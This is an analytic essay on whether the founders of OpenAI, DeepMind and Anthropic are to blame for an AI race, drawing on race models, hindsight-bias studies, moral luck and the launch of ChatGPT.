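The same email casts doubt on the other founders' motives. Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive, since his reasons kept changing, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of financial returns had influenced their own decisions. Musk left the board in February 2018, and a year later OpenAI created a company that could pay its investors up to a hundred times their money. According to The Fletcher School, the original non-profit holds 26% of the business after a further restructuring. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that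 OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement.

None of this proves that the founders were insincere in 2015. But their argument required OpenAI to be large enough to counterbalance Google, while the safeguards in that argument depended on OpenAI staying too small to need investors.

### Would it provoke a race?

OpenAI and DeepMind were competing for staff before OpenAI was publicly announced. On the morning of 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000–200,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million. OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in its first few years, so the announcement made its challenge to Google look much larger than its immediate plans. By February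 2016 Musk was telling his colleagues to do "whatever it takes" to hire the best people, or DeepMind would beat them.

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* objects that a close competitor makes DeepMind more dangerous. A weak OpenAI could not counterbalance DeepMind, while a strong one would give Google a reason to hurry. The founders might reply that competition also limits what a company can do with its power, for example because customers and staff can leave. This is true, but that limit doesn't make any company test its AI for longer.

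In its April 2018 charter (available in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents), OpenAI expressed concern that the late stages of AGI development might become a race without enough time for safety. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

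OpenAI's promise in its charter to help a competitor win is good evidence that the founders took the danger seriously, since few companies would make such a promise. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was value-aligned, and its founders had created it because they distrusted the most likely candidate. The promise also applied only near the end of a race, when companies might already have spent years pushing one another to move faster. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying on the cutting edge of AI capabilities. After the charter was published in 2018, nobody at OpenAI could claim not to have considered the possibility of a race.

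The founders also had less drastic options in 2015. One was the DeepMind ethics board, which Hassabis had invited Musk to join, but Musk agreed to Altman's plan that June, about two months before the board first met. Another was a public letter calling for regulation, which Altman intended to publish but preferred to delay until the laboratory was under way. *Here we are in 2026 and AI is scary smart* (2026) reports Musk's testimony that he did raise the dangers of AI with President Obama.

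### What an extra team does

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues can help show what happens when another laboratory enters a race. Teams in the model give up more safety for speed when their enmity *e* is high, or when the maximum capability *µ* is low and skill therefore matters less. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none would gain by changing its level of safety while the others kept theirs the same.

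A lone team has nobody to beat, so it takes full precautions. If *µ* and *e* are both 1 and no team knows how capable anyone is, adding a second team raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 50%. A third team raises it to 67%, and a fourth to 75%. This is a problem for the founders' argument. If Google was close to a monopoly, OpenAI was the second team, which adds the most risk. If Google already had several serious rivals, OpenAI added less risk, but there was no monopoly for it to break.

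The founders could still have been rational given their own preferences. At an enmity of 1, they would consider a safe AGI in Google's hands as bad as a disaster, so they would see no value in letting Google proceed alone. By entering, they gain a 25% chance of building a safe AGI themselves. But for everyone who doesn't mind which company wins, their entry raises the risk of disaster from zero to 50%. Proportionality requires the founders to count those people's interests as well as their own fear of Google.

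The result changes if each team knows its own capability *x* but not anyone else's. Let *K* = *en* − *e* + 1, where *n* is the number of teams. In equilibrium a team chooses a safety level of *x*/*K*, capped at 1, so only teams with *x* below *K* choose less than full safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)*K*) if *µ* is below *K*, and (*K*/*µ*)ⁿ/(*n* + 1) otherwise.

| What each team knows | *µ* | *e* | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
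|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's capability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Only its own capability | 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 44% |
| Only its own capability | 4 | 0.5 | 4.7% | 4.0% |

In the last row, the extra teams make the world slightly safer. The winner cuts corners 24% of the time with five teams, up from 14% with two. But the best of five teams is usually fairly capable, so when it does cut corners, it gives up only half as much safety on average. If nobody knows any team's capability, *µ* is 1 and enmity is only 0.2, five teams are as safe as one.

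The last row is a weak defence of OpenAI's founders. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers at the time were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. When teams are that ignorant, an extra team never lowers the risk. Low enmity would have been a better defence, but Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

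The model is ambiguous about openness. With two teams, risk rises from 50% to 67% if they learn each other's capabilities, which suggests that publishing results might be dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing discoveries among the ways to build trust, and trust lowers enmity. The model leaves out the harm that a successful monopolist might do to everyone else, so it can't show that the founders were wrong to fear Google, only that their remedy had a downside they needed to weigh.

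### The trial and Musk's admission

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed the non-profit to which he had given $38 million. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to reject his claims unanimously. *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports the jury's finding that Musk knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 and so missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury's role was advisory, but *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that the judge accepted the verdict the same day. Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its original commitments. The jury was also not asked to decide whether OpenAI had started or intensified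 a race.

At the trial, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers called as an expert, said that a "winner-take-all" struggle over AI was threatening humanity. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that this did not by itself show a breach by OpenAI. Musk testified that he would have created an open-source non-profit "with or without" Altman and Brockman (Robertson, 2026, *Musk says he would have created something like OpenAI on his own*). If so, Altman can use the replacement argument and say that something like OpenAI would have existed without him. Musk's testimony makes that argument harder for Musk himself to use.

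Musk's admission two months later is better evidence about his intentions than about OpenAI's effect. He can't observe what would have happened without OpenAI any better than others can, and estimates of its effect on the timeline vary enormously. His word "counterweight" matches his emails from 2018, so he probably did not invent the motive after losing in court. But he may have foreseen the acceleration even if he did not intend it, since somebody had warned him in January 2016 that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world.

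His later conduct also weakens the excuse, since someone who truly regretted an unintended effect would be expected to try not to cause it again. When he launched his own company, xAI, in 2023, he said he didn't want a "unipolar world where one company dominates in AI" (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already competing in public by then, so no one company dominated, but he used the same argument to add another competitor. In the 2026 interview he concluded that all roads lead to acceleration, so one can either be sad about it or "join the club".

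### A rival that was far behind

Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein had a stronger reason to fear a rival. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the following summer Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, persuaded Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939. They warned that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and urged the government to support research on uranium. The government at first responded with a committee and a grant of $6,000. The large American project began only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, so historians can reasonably doubt how much the letter hastened it.

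Germany turned out to be far behind. In 1942 its army gave up on building a bomb in time for the war, and American investigators learned this from captured papers in late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project once he learned there was no German bomb to deter, but almost everyone else carried on. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition against dropping the bomb on Japan without first offering it terms of surrender. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

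Their mistake was reasonable, because they could not visit German laboratories and losing to Hitler would have been a catastrophe. OpenAI's founders had much less excuse for misjudging their rival, since DeepMind published its research and Musk sat on its ethics board. Szilard had also urged physicists to keep their results secret to avoid helping Germany, while OpenAI began by publishing research that DeepMind could use.

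Someone who starts a race because of a reasonable mistake about a rival is excused only until they discover the truth. Musk's forecast about DeepMind covered two to three years, and that period ended in early 2019 without a "deep mind". OpenAI did not take this as a reason to slow down, and in March 2019 it announced that it would need to raise many billions of dollars.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They disagreed with OpenAI's direction and wanted a company that put safety first. Anthropic has justified building powerful AI by arguing that someone will build it anyway, that some safety research requires access to the most capable models, and that a leading company can set standards for others to copy. OpenAI made a similar argument in its charter, that safety advocacy would be insufficient without technical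 leadership.

Defenders of Anthropic can point out that it joined a race that already existed. In the simplest version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a fourth team adds eight percentage points to the risk, compared with fifty for a second team. Anthropic also had some success in setting standards. In 2023 it published a policy that tied the development of more powerful models to stricter safety measures, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. It has also given up business on principle. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026), the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for wanting to restrict the use of its AI in mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

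In the same episode, rival companies quickly accepted the terms that Anthropic had rejected, which shows how little a careful competitor can achieve alone. The argument for founding Anthropic is also available to anyone who trusts themselves more than the current leaders. Suppose ten groups each consider founding a safer laboratory that would actually make things worse, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The founders can all be sincere, because the groups that act are those most optimistic about what they can do.

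On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a protest against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". It calls Anthropic's safety branding misleading and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the protest's organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

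Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. They include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of accelerating AI. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic's branding is misleading without agreeing that it has made the race worse. Some signatories also have their own AI companies to promote. The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they object to Anthropic in particular because it claims to be different.

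It is not inconsistent to build something you consider dangerous if you believe the alternative is worse. But Anthropic's founders had less excuse than OpenAI's for underestimating the side effects, because they had seen at OpenAI how a laboratory's need for money could change it. Anthropic's closest equivalent to Rotblat's decision to leave was a commitment to pause, which set out in advance when the company would stop. Without one, it is harder to tell what evidence would persuade Anthropic that its part in the race was no longer justified. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that its new shareholders paid more than $81 billion, and those shareholders have little reason to want it to stop.

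## Hindsight bias, outcome bias and moral luck in judging the founders

Anyone who now judges the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI knows that a race followed. Suppose that in 2010 a new AGI company had a 5% chance of setting off a race. Someone who looks back and thinks the chance must have been 30% is showing hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was once we know it happened. Someone who accepts the 5% but thinks worse of the decision to start the company because the race happened is showing outcome bias.

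Moral luck is a philosophical problem, not a psychological one. A founder could not control whether rivals appeared or how they behaved. If he deserves more blame because they appeared, his blame depends partly on luck, and philosophers disagree about whether that is possible.

### How likely the past looks

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, Fischhoff gave about 370 students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Some students estimated the chances of four possible outcomes without knowing how the war ended. On average, they gave a British victory a 34% chance and a Gurka victory 21%. Others first read that a particular outcome had happened, though usually it had not. Students who read that the British had won gave a British victory a 57% chance, and those who read that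 the Gurkas had won gave a Gurka victory 38%.

Telling people that an outcome had happened raised their estimate of its probability in all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, by about 11 percentage points on average, and roughly doubled the odds they gave it. At that rate, a 5% chance of a race would seem afterwards to have been about 9%. The distortion may be larger, because the effect on the odds was largest for unlikely outcomes.

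Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff told another 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and their estimates for the reported outcomes were still about nine points too high. The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won thought it mattered a good deal that British officers had learned caution from early defeats, while students who believed the Gurkas had won thought it mattered much less. Likewise, Shane Legg's remark about "some kind of arms race" now looks like the most important thing he said in his 2011 interview, but a reader at the time had no obvious reason to pick it out.

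Hindsight also distorts people's memories of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people in a study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth estimated the chances of various events, including a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. A founder who now recalls having always expected a race may therefore be sincerely mistaken.

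FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failed ones. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a moderately large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failed attempts, from 2024 and 2025, also examined whether depressive symptoms alter the bias. This record would be worrying on its own, but other researchers have found hindsight bias with quite different materials.

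### Marking a decision down for its result

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether a decision's outcome affects how people judge it, even when they know the probabilities. They gave 20 undergraduates 15 medical decisions to rate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

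Across all matched pairs of cases, students rated the successful decision higher 44% of the time and the failed one higher 9% of the time. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count, and seven said they should not. Those seven still showed outcome bias, as did all four students who said they had ignored the results.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a larger sample of 692 people and again found that outcomes affected how participants rated decisions.

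People also judge a choice by what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. When he took the $200, students rated his decision at 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if he would have lost the gamble, and 9.3 if he would have won it.

Outcome bias can make caution look foolish. After ChatGPT succeeded, Google's decision not to widely release its own conversational model looked like a blunder. If the public had found ChatGPT useless or offensive, the same decision, based on the same evidence, would have looked wise. Executives who expect investors to judge them this way have a reason to launch early, so outcome bias may intensify a race.

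### From a bad result to a finding of negligence

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and judges and juries nearly always assess it after the harm has happened. American lawyers often define reasonable care by a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

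Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, used this formula in an experiment with 76 Stanford undergraduates. In their scenario, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and could hire an operator through the winter for $100,000 a year, who could raise the bridge to prevent a flood that would cost $1 million. The precaution is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of such a flood is above 10% a year. Among students acting as a planning committee before any flood, 24% chose to hire the operator. Others acted as jurors after a flood, and 57% of them held the city responsible, although the judge told them to consider only what it knew when it decided.

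The committee's view seems to have been better. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years and had never risen as high as the new bridge. The flood in the story also depended on a loose barge getting stuck.

The judge warned half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have gone differently, but this had almost no effect. Legal training may not help much either. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment in which professional judges who knew the outcome considered the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

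Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten experiments, with 2,043 participants in all, on how a bad result leads to blame. In the main story, a farmer called Ms Russel expects no flood this year, so she spends the money for flood barriers on new kitchens for her workers. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the workers' houses and kills a man and his two children.

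Participants who read about the deaths thought Ms Russel had less reason to expect a dry year. They therefore tended to think she should have been aware of a substantial risk, and blamed her more. These two judgments accounted for nearly all of the extra blame in the first experiment. By contrast, about two-thirds of the increase in punishment came directly from the deaths.

Kneer and Skoczeń then tried several ways of reducing the effect. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the flood raised blame and punishment. A value of 0 would mean the flood made no difference.

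| What participants did | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Read one ending | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the risk before reading the ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Compared two farmers, one for each ending | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Read both endings, then learned which was real | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Read an expert's statement that the risk had been 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |

When participants compared the two farmers, most blamed both equally. The extra blame in the other experiments therefore seems to be a mistake by people's own standards. Kneer and Skoczeń combined these results with those from a second story, about a speeding driver. In the combined data, estimating the risk beforehand did not significantly reduce the outcome's effect on blame, but reading both endings or an expert's estimate of the risk did. Even so, over half of the people who read the expert's estimate of 5% gave a higher one themselves.

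These results may explain why the judge's warning failed in Duluth. He only asked jurors to imagine a different outcome, whereas Kneer and Skoczeń wrote one out for their participants.

### May results count at all?

A judge who avoids both biases still has to decide whether a founder deserves more blame because a race followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) traces the modern debate about moral luck to a pair of articles by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. The debate starts from what the encyclopedia calls the Control Principle, that we can be morally judged for something only to the extent that it depends on things under our control. Yet most of us blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose bullet missed because the intended victim happened to trip.

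Nagel describes four kinds of luck that raise this problem:

- Resultant luck is luck in how things turn out. Two drivers forget to have their brakes checked, but only one of them meets a child in the road.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations we face. A Nazi collaborator might have led a blameless life if his employer had sent him to Argentina in 1929.
- Constitutive luck is luck in our character and abilities.
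- Causal luck is luck in the earlier events that determine what we do, and it leads to the problem of free will.

Vicarious, a Californian company founded in 2010, closely resembled DeepMind. Both companies set out to build AI with human-level intelligence and attracted money from Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. Vicarious never became a leading laboratory, and an Alphabet subsidiary bought it in 2022. Hardly anyone accuses its founders of starting a race. If the two sets of founders took the same risk on the same evidence, the Control Principle implies that they are equally to blame. But DeepMind's methods were arguably more promising from the start, in which case its founders knowingly took a greater risk.

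It is hard to limit how far the Control Principle excuses the founders, because they also did not choose their talents, their upbringing or the decade in which chips became cheap enough for their methods to work. Nagel thought that if we subtract everything that depends on luck, nothing remains to judge. We could then neither credit the founders for their discoveries nor blame them for the race.

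Bernard Williams discusses a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family for Tahiti without knowing whether he will become a great artist. Williams thinks that only success could justify the choice, so nobody can tell at the time whether it is justified. If the painter is injured on the way, the question stays open, but if he arrives and turns out to have no talent, he was wrong to go. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) list Neville Chamberlain and the American Revolution as similar cases.

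OpenAI's founders gambled that a well-meaning laboratory could build AGI and keep it safe. If OpenAI builds AGI and loses control of it, on Williams's view the founders were wrong in the same way as an untalented Gauguin. If a war destroys its data centres first, we will never know whether they were wrong. But Williams accepts that Gauguin's family could still reproach him even if he became a great painter. In OpenAI's case, everyone who might be harmed is in the family's position, and very few of them had any say in the gamble.

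One reply to Nagel and Williams is that a result changes only what we know about someone's fault. A successful murder is some evidence that the killer was determined and planned carefully. If we knew that the killer and a would-be killer had the same intentions and commitment, we would blame them equally. Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, argues that luck in outcomes never affects what people deserve. Kneer and Skoczeń's results fit this reply well, because their participants blamed the unlucky farmer mostly for negligence they had inferred from the flood.

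Michael Zimmerman distinguishes between how much someone is responsible for and how blameworthy they are. DeepMind's founders may be responsible for a race while Vicarious's are not, even if both groups are equally blameworthy.

Results can also affect what people owe. Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think it strange if he felt only what a bystander feels, and would expect him to want to make amends. Susan Wolf considers it a virtue to take responsibility for the consequences of our actions, even when we are not to blame for them. Geoffrey Hinton, who partly regrets his life's work, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He could reasonably feel that he owed the public these warnings even if he had done nothing wrong.

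Critics of this position object that if it is fitting for people to blame themselves more when they do more harm, we have no good reason to deny that they are more to blame. But the lorry driver can owe the child's parents more than a luckier driver would and still be no worse as a person or a driver. Together, Zimmerman and Wolf seem to explain why we treat DeepMind and Vicarious differently, without making the founders' blame depend on what their rivals later did.

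### A race that has not finished

Unlike the jurors in the Duluth experiment, people judging the founders don't yet know the outcome. If they judge by results, they have to use the present state of the AI race or their own forecasts.

Suppose two people agree about everything the founders knew and intended in 2015, but one now expects AI to kill everyone and the other expects it to cure ageing. The first will probably consider the founders reckless, and the second may call them visionaries. A forecast is evidence of how well the founders decided only if it rests on reasons available to them in 2015.

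A good outcome could mislead us too. Suppose a founder accepts a 20% risk of disaster for no good reason. Four times out of five, no disaster will follow, and people will probably praise the founder's courage. Baron and Hershey point out that we don't usually hold inquiries into decisions that turn out well.

One way to check for hindsight or outcome bias is to ask whether we would have judged OpenAI's 2015 founding the same way in 2021, before ChatGPT. New evidence about 2015, such as the emails from Musk's lawsuit, can justify a different verdict now. If the verdict has changed only because the race is now faster or more frightening, we are judging the founders by what happened later.

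### Judging an act as of its date

A fair judge first fixes the date of the act, because a founder makes many decisions and knows more each time. The judge then considers only what was available by that date, including warnings, reassuring evidence and failed predictions. For example, Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A reasonable person in 2010 would have discounted new predictions of AGI somewhat because of failures like his. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

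The table applies this to the announcement of OpenAI on 11 December 2015.

| Evidence | Date | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Simon's failed prediction | 1965 | Yes, in the founders' favour |
| Legg's warning of an arms race | 2011 | Yes, against them |
| Armstrong and colleagues' model of AI races | 2013 | Yes, against them |
| Ng's comparison with Mars | March 2015 | Yes, in their favour |
| Scott Alexander's essay against open AI | 17 December 2015 | Only for the decision to carry on |
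| The success of ChatGPT | November 2022 | No |

Next, we should write out a specific history in which the laboratory failed, and ask how we would judge its founders. Suppose that in 2017 OpenAI can't raise the money for more computing power, closes, and loses its staff to Google. If we would then regard its founders as harmless idealists, our present anger comes mostly from the result. But we may still object that they challenged Google without a plan for avoiding a race, in which case we object to the decision itself.

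Kneer and Skoczeń supplied an expert's figure for the risk of the flood. Nobody can do that for the risk of a race, but we can try a range of figures and see whether the verdict changes. On Hand's formula, a precaution that is worthwhile at a probability of 1% is also worthwhile at 5% or 10%. Talking privately to DeepMind about safety would have been a very small burden for OpenAI's founders, so they should have done it even if a race was quite unlikely. Abandoning the whole project would have been a much larger burden, and might be justified at 10% but not at 5%. Hindsight bias is therefore a better defence for founding OpenAI than for neglecting easy precautions.

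### When somebody did know

People who know about hindsight bias can make the opposite mistake and accept too readily that nobody could have known. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that foresight may also be biased, because people may underestimate the chance of something that has never happened.

A bad result can also be good evidence of what somebody knew. Suppose a judge has no records from a company and thinks it equally likely that its founder's evidence pointed to a 5% or a 50% chance of a race. Before she learns what happened, her average estimate of the chance the evidence pointed to is 27.5%. If a race follows, the higher figure becomes ten times as likely as the lower one, and her estimate should rise to about 46%. *Finding Error* defends this kind of inference when defendants were in a position to know the risk and now have a reason not to be open about it. Nobes and Panagiotaki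 leave open whether people blame agents more after bad outcomes because of hindsight bias or because they update rationally. The inference weakens as we find documents that show directly what the founders knew.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses how a race could lead developers to neglect safety. Before co-founding OpenAI, Musk recommended the book publicly in August 2014, and Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015. They can hardly claim that nobody could have known a race was possible.

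A warning alone does not prove that OpenAI's founders were at fault. Duluth's disaster commission had recommended that the city consider hiring an operator, and the city could still reasonably decline because the expected damage was less than the cost. The founders had no comparable figures, and the potential harm was far greater than the flooding of a bakery. They did not mention the risk of a race when they announced their company.

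## Rivals' free choices: the launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the end of March 2023, Microsoft had hurriedly added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and Google had opened one called Bard to the public. OpenAI could not make either company do this. Any harm from their haste also depended on decisions by their own executives.

Intervening agency is philosophers' term for another person's free choice that comes between an act and its harmful result. If such a choice absolves whoever acted first of responsibility, then almost everyone accused of intensifying the AI race is absolved too, because a race consists of people reacting to one another.

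### Enabling, provoking and inducing

Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, gives two examples. In one, someone lends a car to a friend, knowing she will use it for an illegal drag race, and she hits a pedestrian. In the other, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The lender and the worker each make the other person's act more likely and could have known this, and the harm would not have happened without what they did.

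Both enable the harm by supplying the means for it. Bazargan-Forward contrasts enabling with motivating, which is drawing someone's attention to a reason to act. One person can motivate another by inducing or provoking them. Someone who hires a killer induces a murder, because he pays in order to bring it about. Someone who insults a stranger in a bar and gets punched has provoked the punch, usually without wanting it.

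The launch of ChatGPT mostly provoked OpenAI's rivals and did little to enable them, since they already had their own language models. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind all the leading language models, so Google did more to enable ChatGPT than ChatGPT did to enable Google's chatbot, Bard. The launch did give rivals useful information about how many people wanted a chatbot, but they could have learned this and still taken their time.

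Provoking people is often harmless, as when a good new restaurant provokes the one next door into improving its menu. Provocation is wrong only if it creates an unreasonable risk that others will do something harmful, or if the provoker hopes they will.

### Does a later choice break the chain?

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a principle that Anglo-American courts accept in various forms. Under this principle, the "free, deliberate and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility if the two were not acting together and the second either intended the harm or recklessly risked it.

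OpenAI's defenders could borrow the principle as a moral excuse, though nobody proposes to prosecute the company for what Google did. They would have to argue that Google was reckless, because the principle doesn't apply if Google's haste was a reasonable response to a serious threat. It also doesn't cover Microsoft, which was OpenAI's partner and built its chatbot on OpenAI's technology.

The principle is also open to doubt. The idea behind it is that responsibility weakens as it passes through another person, which Bazargan-Forward compares to the effect of a resistor in an electrical circuit. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish thought this idea was deeply ingrained in us but admitted that its origin was "a bit mysterious".

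Suppose the construction worker removes the keys but forgets the parking brake on a night when forecasters expect a gale, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into a building. If vandals were as likely as the wind to move the bulldozer, the worker seems no less at fault for leaving the keys than for forgetting the brake. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, among others, criticizes the view that a later free choice reduces the first person's blame. One reason to agree is that the vandal's decision does not change what the worker knew or could control when he went home.

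People are often less predictable than the weather, which may make the principle seem right, but someone who provokes a race can still add more risk than anyone who joins it. Suppose that a launch raises the chance that a rival skips its safety tests by 60 percentage points, and that skipping them raises the chance of some serious harm by five points. The launch then adds three points of risk (0.6 × 5), while the rival's decision adds five. But if three rivals react this way and each could cause a separate harm, the launch adds about nine points in total, more than any one rival does.

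Bazargan-Forward leaves open whether intervening agency makes the first person less blameworthy, but argues that it makes the second person's conduct worse. The vandal wrongs both the owner of the damaged property and the worker, whom he makes answerable for the damage. By the same reasoning, if launching ChatGPT was unreasonably risky, a careless response by Google would have wronged OpenAI as well as the public. OpenAI could hardly complain, though, without hypocrisy. Bazargan-Forward compares the case of a man who gets rid of his guns by throwing them out of his car in a crime-ridden neighbourhood. A criminal who picks one up and commits murder wrongs the man as well as the victim, but the man would be hypocritical to protest.

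### Why blame is not a fixed sum

Google can deserve more blame without OpenAI deserving less. Compensation is different because the total is fixed. If victims are owed $1 million and Google pays $700,000, only $300,000 remains for OpenAI to pay.

*How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg 2023) explains why blame is different. In its example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He truthfully tells Omar, a robber, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and is 80% confident that Omar will kill Mouzone in revenge. Omar could resist the urge but freely decides to kill him. Blomberg argues that Stringer is just as blameworthy as if he had shot Mouzone himself with an 80% chance of success. He considers both men fully blameworthy, meaning that they have no excuse and that their blame is in proportion to the harm they intended and foresaw.

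Omar's guilt doesn't reduce Stringer's. If it did, a murderer could become less guilty by recruiting accomplices. Likewise, further faults in Google's conduct don't make OpenAI less blameworthy.

A more important difference between OpenAI and Stringer is that nobody has shown that OpenAI wanted Google to be careless. Blomberg thinks that people who recklessly or negligently bring about someone else's wrongdoing are only partly to blame for it. How much OpenAI is to blame therefore depends on what its leaders could have expected in November 2022 and why they released ChatGPT.

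### Two weeks in November

For most of 2022 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4, a much more capable model than its earlier ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that officials considered launching a chat assistant alongside it in March 2023. In mid-November they heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. According to four people familiar with the matter, Altman then told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One of the four recalled the sudden feeling that "we got to ship this in two weeks".

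Kevin Roose had reported much the same in a February 2023 New York Times column, which *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reproduces. Some OpenAI executives feared rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 came out. They also thought feedback on an older model would help them improve GPT-4. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot that ran on an improved version of GPT-3 and launched it within 13 days.

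Anthropic did have a chatbot, but the rumour that the company was about to release it was false, according to *Book review*, which draws on Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. OpenAI therefore hurried to beat a launch that Anthropic had not planned. Musk had earlier hurried in a similar way to beat a DeepMind breakthrough that did not happen.

Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected much of ChatGPT. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. In an account that Willison (2023) quotes, employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to New Savanna (2023).

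The launch seemed so minor that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, later said the board had no advance notice and learned of ChatGPT on Twitter.

### How Google and Microsoft responded

Four weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, explained in an interview why the company was not giving the public free access to such models. He said it would be irresponsible at that stage to let people mass-produce material without any controls (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). Google was concerned about misuse and about models that state falsehoods.

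In December Google declared a "code red", its term for an emergency that takes priority over other work. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, demanded that DeepMind turn to building a large language model. In January Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. The launch of ChatGPT can't have prompted all of that investment, since the companies were already discussing further funding in October 2022.

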